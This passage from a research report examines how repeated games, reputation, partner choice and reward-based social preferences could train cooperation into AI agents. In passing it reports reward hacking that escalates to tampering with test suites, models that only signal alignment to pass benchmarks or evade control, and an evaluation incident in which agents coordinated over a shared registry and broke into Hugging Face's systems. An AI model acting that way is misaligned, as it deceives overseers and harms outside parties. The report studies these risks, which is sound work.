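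This kind of outcome is stable only if the disliked model wins more than 10 percent of the time when both answers are misaligned, which requires a less harsh judge than in the case Mattsson describes. If it wins less than that, the favoured model also gains by switching to misaligned answers, and the two populations keep cycling. The result also depends on the judge ignoring the dislike whenever only one answer is aligned. If the judge applied it in every comparison, the disliked model would have less to gain from misbehaving. Mattsson's model is therefore best read as a warning that biased approval can reward the wrong behaviour when the bias is larger than the judge's error rate.

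### Reinforcement learning on tasks

Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. The model may face the same checker thousands of times, but this doesn't make w high in any useful sense, because the checker has nothing to gain from the model's help. Users benefit when the tests measure what they need, but biologists would not call this cooperation, since they reserve the word for behaviour that selection favoured because it benefits the recipient. In the John Templeton Foundation white paper's example, a fly that lays its eggs in cow dung benefits from the cow, but the cow is not cooperating with it.

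A model that can pass the tests without benefiting anybody has an incentive to do so. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), increasing pressure leads models first to exploit their evaluators' biases and later to tamper with the test suites and other tools that measure their success.

Task training may also undo what earlier stages taught. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that often has to choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. A practice environment that rewards only completion favours agents that always choose the task. Agents can learn the right balance from people who sometimes reward good conduct, which Brennan and colleagues call socialization, but later practice on tasks alone pushes them back towards always choosing the task.

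Suppose an agent has met 100 conflicts of this kind, and people rewarded conduct in 80 of them, so it chooses conduct 80 percent of the time. After 10 more conflicts in which only the task earns a reward, it chooses conduct 73 percent of the time, and after 60 such conflicts, 50 percent. If it had started with 1,000 conflicts in the same proportions, the drop to 50 percent would have taken 600. Long socialization therefore protects an agent against a complete reversal, but violations become more frequent well before that point. An agent that forgets its older experience has less protection.

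Brennan and colleagues found similar effects of memory in small neural networks, but large language models may not learn this way. If they do, a designer could keep rewarding good conduct throughout task training instead of only beforehand. Adding conduct to the score with a fixed weight is less reliable, because a valuable enough task will outweigh it. A flat prohibition would survive any amount of task training, even if the prohibition were mistaken.

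### Training several agents together

Multi-agent training is the only stage where a designer can directly set nearly all the conditions for cooperation. The designer can choose how often two agents meet and what each learns about the other's past, and can arrange agents in small neighbourhoods or lasting groups. Copies of a model start out equal and arguably count as relatives. A shared reward can make them depend on one another.

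But training agents together doesn't by itself give them a reason to cooperate. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on how often its answers beat those of other models. Because one model's win is the other's loss, two models can't both gain by cooperating. The basic requirement that b exceed c therefore fails, so none of Nowak's thresholds can be met.

Where the conditions do hold, they usually hold between AI agents, with no people involved. Brennan and colleagues describe an incident from the summer of 2026 that illustrates the danger, although it happened during an evaluation and they caution that it does not reveal how the agents acquired their behaviour. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task each, in separate computing environments. The agents turned a shared software registry into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,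 and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators also found agents that refused, and some that helped others without benefiting themselves. A communication channel and a common task thus allowed a great deal of cooperation, much of it at an outsider's expense. A designer who wants agents to cooperate with people has to include people, or convincing stand-ins, in the environment and let their gains and losses affect the agents' rewards.

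### Deployment

Once a model is in use, its internal settings usually stay fixed, so a user who treats it well is not training it. Selection still affects which models survive, starting with tests before release. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) points out that automated benchmarks dominate decisions about which models to release, so models that are good at signalling alignment have an advantage.

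Afterwards, people decide which systems to pay for, repair and copy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this with families of AI systems that share technology. Some copies spend part of their resources on serving people, and others spend everything on copying themselves. People reward the helpful ones with probability s and the selfish ones with probability 1 − s. If people can't tell them apart, so that s is one half, selection never favours service, even if service makes people richer and better able to support AI, because selfish families share in that support without contributing to it. If the reward is worth three times the resources spent on service, s must be at least two thirds for selection to favour copies that always serve. The condition has the same form as the rule for kin selection, with 2s − 1 in place of r.

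People may offer no regular reward and only restore helpful systems after a failure. Suppose that a failure strikes a whole family in 2 percent of cycles of training and deployment, and that service takes up a fifth of a copy's resources. By Lo and Zhao's formula, selection favours service from at most 10 percent of copies, even if people judge perfectly. It favours none once a family can restore itself about a tenth as well as people can. The model is very simplified, but these results suggest that systems must depend on people considerably before selection favours much service. People can't simply make up for weak dependence with heavy penalties, because in the same model penalties that are too strong favour systems that evade control or merely appear to comply.

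People also have to cooperate with the AI. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play the prisoner's dilemma against either other people or an artificial agent. The type of partner made no difference in single games, but people cooperated less with the artificial agent in games with a fixed number of repetitions. They were more willing to defect against the agent when they expected it to cooperate, even though it was playing on behalf of another person. An AI that learned reciprocity from partners like these would learn to withhold its help.

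Other experiments found more cooperation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played repeated games with no fixed end against a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and cooperation was high. The absence of a known last round may have contributed, but the players could also talk to the chatbot, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) compared agents with selfish, cooperative and fair personas in an experiment with 1,152 participants. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as other people did, so a machine that always helps may invite exploitation. But the fair agents were not completely honest. Like the human players, they occasionally broke promises they had made before the game.

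### A checklist for a proposed environment

Anyone who proposes to train cooperation, or who has to judge such a proposal, can work through the following steps.

1. Write down b and c for each kind of encounter, in the units that training actually rewards. If helping costs the agent nothing, it will not learn to help at a cost.
2. Name everyone who receives the benefits and everyone who can return them. If people appear on neither list, the environment can at best teach agents to cooperate with each other.
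3. Measure the average number of rounds per pair. Subtract one divided by that number from 1 to get w, and compare it with c/b. Confirm that agents recognise old partners and can't predict the last round.
4. Find out how often an agent has correct information about a new partner, and use that figure for q. Count false good reputations as ignorance.
5. If the plan relies on similarity, neighbourhoods or groups, calculate r, k or n/m, and include any reshuffling of members.
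6. Check the strategies at the start. A few reciprocators among many defectors need a w far above the minimum.
7. Repeat the calculation for the party that can offer the least in return, which will often be a person.
8. Let a cheated partner leave, then see how quickly the cheat finds another victim.
9. Add an agent that only appears to cooperate. If it earns more than an honest one, training will favour it.
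10. Look at what the next stage of training rewards. If it rewards only tasks, measure cooperation again afterwards.

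## Training agents with repeated games, reputation and choice of partner

The most literal way to apply the evolution of cooperation to AI is to have agents play games with one another and reinforce or copy whatever behavior gets the most reward. But an environment that passes every check in the previous section can still produce defectors, because most of the thresholds there are for sustaining cooperation once it exists, and training has to establish it first.

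### Setting up the games

The designer first chooses which games the agents will play. Agents trained on a single game can learn a habit that works only for that game's payoffs, and tit-for-tat makes no sense in a game without one obvious cooperative move. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote a program that generates a new game for every encounter. In one game, a player can pay 1 to give another player 3. In the next, a player can pay 1 to give 3 to one partner, pay 2 to give 7 to another, or keep everything. The moves are unlabeled and randomly ordered, so an agent has to work out from the payoffs which move helps whom.

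An agent can train against copies of itself, other learners, or a fixed set of strategies. Copies are convenient, but they share the agent's habits, so training with them never tests how well those habits work with other kinds of partner. Memory limits what an agent can learn about any partner. Remembering one round is enough to play tit-for-tat, but noticing that a partner cheats once in ten rounds takes a longer record.

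The designer also decides what agents can find out about partners they have never met. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of this information in a donation game, where one agent in each pair can give up c points to give the other b points and no pair meets twice. If only the two of them see what the donor did, self-interested agents always defect. If everyone sees it, cooperation can last if γ ≥ c/b, where γ is how much an agent values a point in the next round compared with a point now. The threshold is the same if only the recipient sees the donor's choice but truthfully tells everyone about it. As in direct reciprocity, cooperation breaks down if agents know which round is the last, even with a complete public record.

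If agents can also refuse partners, a bad record becomes expensive for whoever has it.

Finally, the designer decides what to reward or copy. In reinforcement learning, each agent's settings shift towards whatever raised its own score. In an evolutionary simulation, agents keep their strategies, and successful agents multiply. A common version is the Moran process, which repeatedly copies one agent, favouring those with high scores, and deletes another at random. Rewarding every agent for the group's total would remove the dilemma, because helping would raise the helper's own reward by 2. But the agents would have no reason to learn when to stop helping someone who only takes.

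### Why separate learners usually end in defection

An independent learner adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score and treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, even though the partner is learning too. When two such learners play a single-round game, each earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so every adjustment moves both towards defection.

Repeating the game changes this only if the partner's behaviour depends on what the learner did before. Early in training it hardly does, because both agents are still acting more or less at random. Defection therefore earns 1 more per round than cooperation, and both agents drift towards it. By the time either could have learned to reciprocate, the other rarely cooperates, so an agent that tries cooperating loses 1 and gets nothing back. A lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors has the same problem, although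 here the agents became defectors by learning from play with each other.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *CoopEval* that earlier research on multi-agent learning supports this for single-round dilemmas. They take it as a warning about simply encouraging language models to be more prosocial, since further optimisation may undo the effect.

### Ways out of the trap

One remedy is to have each agent account for its partner's learning. Suppose each pair plays five rounds on average, and an agent must choose among three strategies, knowing that its partner will then learn the best reply. If the agent always cooperates, the partner learns to defect, and the agent loses 1 point per round. If it always defects, the partner defects too, and both get nothing. If it plays tit-for-tat, the partner learns to cooperate, because steady cooperation earns 10 points in total, while steady defection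 earns 3 in the first round and nothing after that. The agent then earns 2 points per round, so tit-for-tat is the best choice. An independent learner never makes this comparison, because it treats its partner's behaviour as fixed.

In symbols, let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first agent's expected score, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' settings. An independent learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A learning-aware agent changes θ₁ to raise

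V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change it expects from its partner's next learning step. That change depends on θ₁, so the agent is partly choosing what its partner will learn. Foerster and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 as "learning with opponent-learning awareness", and found that pairs of such agents arrived at tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The method requires an agent to know roughly what its partner's payoffs are and how its partner learns, which is much easier to find out about another program than about a person. An agent that can predict how its partner will learn also has a general ability to steer it, so it could teach the partner to cooperate or to accept a bad bargain.

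Another remedy is to vary the agent's training partners. In a population of only reciprocators, an agent that always cooperates earns the same 2 per round as one that plays tit-for-tat, so training does not maintain the willingness to retaliate. That willingness can fade unnoticed until a defector appears and earns 3 per round from everyone. Including some defectors in training keeps retaliation useful. But if some partners help unconditionally, the agent will discover that exploiting them earns 3 instead of 2, and training will reinforce the exploitation unless other agents see it and respond.

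Choice of partner can also make cooperation more rewarding than defection. Suppose that agents choose partners by their record, that an agent nobody chooses earns 0, and that any agent that gets a partner gets a cooperative one. A cooperator then earns 2 each time it plays and a defector earns 3, so cooperators earn more overall if defectors play less than two thirds as often. In general, defectors must play less than 1 − c/b times as often as cooperators. But agents have to learn to choose well, and early in training, when they all behave erratically, a partner's record predicts little. A designer can start with some agents that already cooperate reliably, so that being selective is worthwhile from the beginning.

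### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take a different approach. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, doesn't learn a rule for each game. It has a general way of valuing outcomes and a method for inferring how its partners value them. Its utility is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ Rⱼ,

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability it assigns to player j having the same kind of utility function. If it is certain that a partner is a fellow reciprocator, it counts the partner's points as equal to its own. If it is certain of the opposite, it ignores them.

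Suppose a player, Bob, can give up 1 point to give Alice 3. Giving is worthwhile for him if 3 × B is more than 1, so B must exceed one third. This is Nowak's threshold c/b, with Bob's belief about Alice in place of relatedness. Bob gives at first because his B starts at 0.5, with the rest of his belief split equally between Alice being selfish and Alice being an unconditional altruist.

Bob then updates his belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each type by the probability that this type would have done what Alice did. If Alice gives, she is very unlikely to be selfish, and B rises to about two thirds. If she keeps her money without provocation, B falls below 5 percent and Bob stops giving, because only a selfish player would do this on purpose and the chance of an accidental move is 2.5 percent.

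Suppose instead that Alice keeps her money after Bob has kept his. She might be selfish, or she might be a reciprocator who has lost faith in Bob. To allow for the second possibility, Bob has to estimate what Alice believes about him, which tit-for-tat never does. He can then tell justified retaliation from selfishness, so one mistake need not start a long feud, as it would between two tit-for-tat players.

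Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated populations of ten, using a Moran process and a new game for every encounter. Selfish players won when each pair met only once or twice, but the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type when pairs met three or more times. With nine meetings per pair, it outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30 percent of moves went wrong. It also succeeded when no pair met twice, if enough encounters were public. In that setting it tolerated accidental moves well, but selfish players took over once observers misread about 7.5 percent of actions. In the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator beat tit-for-tat and several more forgiving strategies under most conditions.

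Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only those it takes to be of its own type. An unconditional altruist is a different type, so once the agent is sure it has met one, B approaches zero and, by the formula, the agent will go on accepting help while giving none. A person who keeps helping an AI regardless of what it does would be in the altruist's position. The simulation also doesn't test how the agent would handle an unfamiliar type of player, because the agent's list of possible types includes every type it can meet there.

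### What prompting and selection leave unchanged

The Bayesian Reciprocator's designers wrote its values and method of inference by hand, and simulated evolution changed only how common it became, so the agent itself was never trained. The same distinction between training and selection applies to experiments on language models. Making the more successful of several finished models more common in a simulation doesn't change any model's weights, the internal settings that carry over to its next task. Prompting a finished model to play a game doesn't change them either.

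Tewolde and colleagues mention two teams, led by Tennant and by Piche, that fine-tuned language models in 2025 towards moral decisions in games of this kind, but they object that such methods depend on providers choosing to use them. The larger experiments described below do not change the models' weights. They show how existing models behave when a designer adds repetition, reputation or contracts, which is the behaviour that further training would start from.

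### CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms using the same four games and six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game in which players contribute to a common pool, a trust game between an investor and a partner, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players name a price and the lower bidder gains at the other's expense. They prompted every model to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

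In the repeated version, the same two models kept playing each other, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. In the reputation versions, the models changed partners every round and saw a record of the new partner's recent games. In one of these versions, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. In the other versions, the models first proposed either a mediator, which played on behalf of anyone who delegated to it, or a contract, which transferred points between players depending on their moves. They then voted on the proposals and played under the winning one.

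A contract can remove the dilemma. In the game used throughout this report, suppose that anyone who defects against a cooperator must transfer 2 to that cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 earned by cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0, so cooperation is now better whatever the partner does.

In the results below, 0 percent is what the players would earn if all defected, and 100 percent if all cooperated. The last column shows the outcome after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, in which the models that scored better became more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not apply replicator dynamics to reputation because partners changed every round.

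| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection amplified whatever the rules of the game rewarded. Without any mechanism, all the models except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time, and selection reduced cooperation further by eliminating GPT-4o. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, the same selection brought nearly full cooperation, because it mostly eliminated models that had handled the mechanism badly.

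The weakness of reputation is surprising, because Tewolde and colleagues prove that the fuller version of reputation can in theory support the same cooperative outcome as the other mechanisms, with simple strategies. The models didn't use partners' records as the theory of indirect reciprocity recommends. They did punish defection, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they didn't reward cooperation, and cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. They also did better with shorter histories and when further rounds were less likely, although fewer expected rounds should have made a good reputation less valuable.

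Contracts did best partly because one good proposal was enough for everybody. But a contract needs someone to enforce it. It would also work equally well on agents with no goodwill, which Tewolde and colleagues present as an advantage, calling their approach "morality-agnostic". In their written reasoning, the models most often justified their choices by their own gain and equilibrium play, and hardly ever by conformity to social norms. These results are much more encouraging for a designer who wants a cooperative strategy than for one who wants concern for others.

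### Gossip, and the norms by which models judge

Reputation may work better when it includes a judgment of the agent's behavior. In Zhu and colleagues' system, after each donation or refusal, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five graded tones. Later donors read these messages alongside their own memories. Zhu and colleagues report that this gossip consistently increased cooperation across eight language models. Agents gradually shut out persistent defectors, and they could discount false messages by checking them against experience. Simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the messages.

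Without gossip, self-interested agents had no reason to donate in this game. DeepSeek-V3.1 never donated, but GPT-4o Mini did so 36 percent of the time. The results may differ from CoopEval's because agents could learn from the messages how others regard an action, as well as what happened. They may also differ because Zhu and colleagues had their agents reflect on how to maximise their long-term score and, in some runs, explained the cooperative equilibrium to them.

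The value of gossip depends on how the agents judge one another. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help, and asked whether that person deserved a good or a bad reputation. Nearly all the models agreed that helping a person in good standing is good and refusing them is bad. They disagreed about people in bad standing, where theorists distinguish four norms. Pires and colleagues simulated how much cooperation each would sustain if everyone followed it, everyone shared the same opinion of each person, and helping brought five times its cost:

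| Norm | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing to help them | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple Standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image Score | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most models fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, and newer versions tended towards Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging, but its advantage vanished in simulations where people formed their own opinions and could disagree. Cooperation under its norm then fell almost to zero, because a justified refusal looked like an offence to anyone with a better opinion of the person refused. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to Image Score, sustained only moderate cooperation but kept most of it when opinions differed. The best norm therefore depends on whether agents share a central record. Nearly all the models also gave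 different verdicts depending on the gender and apparent cultural background of the names in the story.

### Selection over generations

Several groups have put language models through simulated generations. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o agents play a donor game under selection. The Claude agents cooperated most and the GPT agents least. The game had a known end, so in theory self-interested players should have defected throughout.

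Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran a later test with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Google's Gemini models, 3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into code. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar used the scores to run a Moran process in populations of twelve agents, each drawing its strategies from one of the three sets, until one attitude had taken over. The test used three styles of prompt and repeated the process 500 times for each condition.

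When the three attitudes started out equally common, cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. Aggression usually failed because aggressive strategies did badly against one another. When one move in ten went wrong at random, aggression took over more often in all twelve combinations. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model this time, so the 2024 ranking of providers didn't hold.

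Each model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so the differences between models may partly reflect programming skill. The cooperative result may also depend on the small populations. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Willis and colleagues ran a similar study with hundreds of agents that copied successful strategies from one another, and found that newer models led to worse outcomes. In all these studies, selection acted on strategies or on copies of finished models, so a population can become fully cooperative without any model in it becoming more inclined to cooperate.

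### How failure shows

New partners may be able to exploit an agent that has learned to cooperate with its training partners. In CoopEval's single-round games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time and scored less than it would have if everyone had defected. In the contract games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too accommodating and earned 56 percent of the gain from full cooperation, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 percent. The average cooperation rate across a population doesn't show these differences, so testers should freeze the trained agent and record its own score against partners it has never met. These should include one that always defects, one that cooperates long enough to earn trust and then cheats, and one that always helps, to test whether the agent itself exploits others.

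Excessive forgiveness is harder to spot because it looks like kindness. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied three-player games in which each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The norms that best sustained cooperation in their model shared the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt", under which a player contributes if both others have good reputations and holds back if exactly one doesn't. When asked to judge players in this game, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back almost regardless of the others' reputations. When the prompt explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free-riding, they accepted holding back against two bad players more often, but still accepted it against a single bad player only in a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues conclude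 that current models are "overly forgiving" and may fail to prevent exploitation in the long run.

This verdict assumes that everyone agrees on who is bad. Pires and colleagues' simulations suggest that when people disagree, a lenient judge may do less damage than a strict one. Strictness was also a danger in Wei and colleagues' model, where 12 of the 128 successful norms could trap a population in a state where nearly everyone had a bad reputation and hardly anyone could recover. An agent needs to stop helping a persistent cheat and notice if the cheat later reforms.

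Cooperation can also collapse when the same game is described differently. Zúñiga Bolívar compared strategies that language models wrote for an explicit prisoner's dilemma with strategies they wrote for an equivalent real-world story, such as a trade negotiation. In populations that began with eight aggressive agents out of twelve, aggressive takeovers were more common with the story version. Their share rose from 12 to 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 22 to 46 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 36 to 60 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 24 to 65 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

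Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same factor can change how often a model cooperates, though in theory it should matter no more than switching from pounds to pence. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, with payoffs scaled by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the scales, but Grok 4.20's ranged from 27 to 91 percent. Instructions didn't reliably increase cooperation. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative, at small and large payoffs alike, and the other three models did the same when the payoffs were very small. A cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs is therefore weak evidence about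 how a model will behave with another.

Han and colleagues also measured whether the models were reciprocating. They compared how much a model's next move depended on its partner's last move with how much it depended on its own. Tit-for-tat depends only on the partner's. All five models depended more on their own last move, though Claude only slightly, and Qwen3 was less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. Part of this may be a statistical effect, since a model that cooperates throughout some games and defects throughout others will seem to be following its own last move. A designer can check whether a particular agent reciprocates by showing it two histories that differ only in the partner's last move. An agent that makes the same next move in both cases isn't reciprocating, even if that move is to cooperate.

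## Building social preferences into the reward

Evolution took many generations to give animals feelings that lead them to help. A designer who trains an AI by reward can try to get a similar effect directly by adding a term to the reward, called a social preference, so that the agent gains points when its partner does well or loses points when the agent cheats. This changes the game for the agent, because each move now has a different total reward. A betrayal that earns 3 points in the original game may be worth only 1 to an agent that loses points for getting ahead of others, and cooperating may then be its best move even in a single round with a stranger.

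### Four feelings as formulas

Let x be the agent's own payoff and y its partner's. Sympathy adds a share s of the partner's payoff:

U = x + s·y.

Helping lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, which adds s·b to U. The agent therefore helps if s > c/b, which is the earlier threshold of 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. The partner's behavior doesn't affect this choice, because helping changes U by 3s − 1 whether the partner helps or defects. Over ten rounds with a constant defector, an agent with s = ½ gives up 10 points and the defector gains 30, yet the agent's U is 5 higher than if it had never helped.

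The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 for people who dislike inequality:

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much an agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. An agent that betrays a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets −1, a gap of 4, so the betrayal is worth 3 − 4β. Mutual cooperation leaves no gap and is worth 2, so cooperating with a cooperator is better if β is above 1/4, or above c/(b + c) in general. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −1 − 4α and defecting is worth 0, so defecting is better however strong either dislike is.

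Two inequality-averse agents can therefore settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on what they expect of each other. With β = ½ and no envy (α = 0), an agent should cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than 50 percent likely to cooperate. If α rises to 1, that threshold rises to 83 percent. Fehr and Schmidt thought that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, so copying the human pattern would make cooperation fragile among strangers.

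A designer can also model guilt as a penalty g on the agent's own defections. If the penalty applies to every defection and g exceeds 1, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. If it applies only to defecting against a cooperator, the agent has no reason to help defectors. Unlike β, this penalty depends on what the agent did, so an agent that gets ahead by luck is not penalized.

Finally, the reward can include approval. Suppose the agent receives a reward of A whenever an onlooker sees it help, which happens with probability q. Helping is worthwhile if qA exceeds 1. If onlookers also approved when it refused to help known cheats, it would learn to be selective about whom it helps.

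The table compares these preferences in a single round. In each pair, the first number is the value of cooperating and the second is the value of defecting.

| Preference | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 or 3 | −1 or 0 |
| Sympathy, s = ½ | 3 or 2.5 | 0.5 or 0 |
| Inequality aversion, α = 1, β = ½ | 2 or 1 | −5 or 0 |
| Guilt over any defection, g = 2 | 2 or 1 | −1 or −2 |
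| Guilt over betraying a cooperator, g = 2 | 2 or 1 | −1 or 0 |
| Approval for helping, A = 2, always seen | 4 or 3 | 1 or 0 |

Whether an agent's cooperation is conditional therefore depends on which feeling the designer builds into its reward. A designer who wants an AI to help people who can't return the favour needs to give it sympathy, or guilt over any defection. That agent would need some other protection against strangers who may cheat.

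### Envy and guilt in a shared orchard

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo et al., 2018) tested Fehr and Schmidt's formula in two games where five agents had to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. In Cleanup, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats, but apples stop growing when waste fills a nearby water source. Cleaning earns nothing, and an agent has to leave the apples to do it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and if the agents strip a patch bare, it never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

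Rewards in these games arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues had each agent compare running totals in which old rewards gradually fade. This lets a small β have a large effect. If the totals keep 95 percent of their value at each step, an agent that eats one apple more than the others is penalized at every step until its lead fades. With β = 0.05, the penalties add up to about 1 point, which is the full value of the apple.

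Guilt worked in Cleanup. In groups where all five agents were penalized for being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned, and the group collected far more apples than groups of selfish agents did. Cleaning was the quickest way to reduce the penalty because it created apples for the others to eat. Envy didn't help there, because fining an agent for eating doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, by contrast, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could keep the orchard alive by fining whoever took too much, though the group lost a great deal to fines. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty from either feeling, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that guilt and envy worked by penalizing agents immediately for harm that would otherwise reach them much later.

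In a simpler test, two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that destroyed the apples its neighbour had not yet eaten, and envious agents pressed it although they gained no apples. When guilty agents had a button that gave away their own apples, they pressed it. Anyone copying human fairness would have to decide whether to include envy as well as guilt.

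Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and nearly everyone in a group had to feel guilty for cooperation to last. Evolutionary models of guilt show the same problem. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) gave players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma a counter for their own offences and a threshold at which they had to make amends by giving up some of their own payoff. Players who made amends whatever their partner did lost out to players who felt no guilt. In this model, guilt survived selection only when it was conditional, with players making amends only if a partner who had also defected did the same. Cooperation could then spread.

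### Who does the work

Psychologists describe how people weigh their own outcomes against others' as an angle, called social value orientation. In McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, each agent compares a target angle with the angle it observes:

observed angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

U = own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|.

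A target of 0° means that all the reward goes to the agent itself, 45° means that everyone gets the same, and 90° means that all of it goes to the others. The weight w sets how much matching the target counts relative to collecting apples. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in groups of five, on Cleanup and a version of Harvest. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The equality score is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent takes everything.

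| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The agents rewarded for equality did hardly better than selfish ones. A likely reason is that the angle ignores the size of the rewards, so one apple each meets a 45° target as well as a hundred each.

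The pure altruists produced much more, but a few of them ended up with most of it. Someone had to eat the apples even though every agent preferred that others have them, so most agents specialised in helping and a minority in receiving. The mixed populations around 75° avoided much of this, and McKee and colleagues credit their diversity. The comparison doesn't establish that, because no population had a uniform target of 75°. At 45°, where there were both uniform and mixed populations, mixing the targets made little difference, so a little self-interest may have helped more than diversity did.

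Another way to keep sympathy from producing servants is to build fairness into it. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a formula from economics:

U = (a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here a is the weight on the agent's own reward. With ρ = 1, U is a plain weighted average, so with a = ½ it equals 2 whether both agents get 2 points or one gets 4 and the other none. With ρ = ½, the equal split is still worth 2, but the unequal one is worth only 1. Lower values of ρ penalise inequality more heavily. The agents applied the formula to their expected future rewards. They collected more reward and shared it more equally than both selfish and inequality-averse agents, because altruism led them to contribute and fairness led them to take turns doing so.

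All these agents can read one another's rewards, which no AI can do with a person. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this access. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses what it learned to estimate another agent's reward from what it sees that agent do. An agent that has learned that going through an open door earns a reward of 10 can recognise that another agent at the door is about to do well. This resembles the way people judge someone's situation by imagining themselves in it.

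In a game called Escape Room, three of five agents must each give up 1 point to pull a lever before the other two can leave through a door and collect 10 points each, so the best possible total is 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Sympathetic agents reached 17 without seeing anyone else's reward, but the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. When Mohamed and colleagues added a long-term record of who had been ahead, the losses were spread across the group, but the total fell to about a quarter of the best possible.

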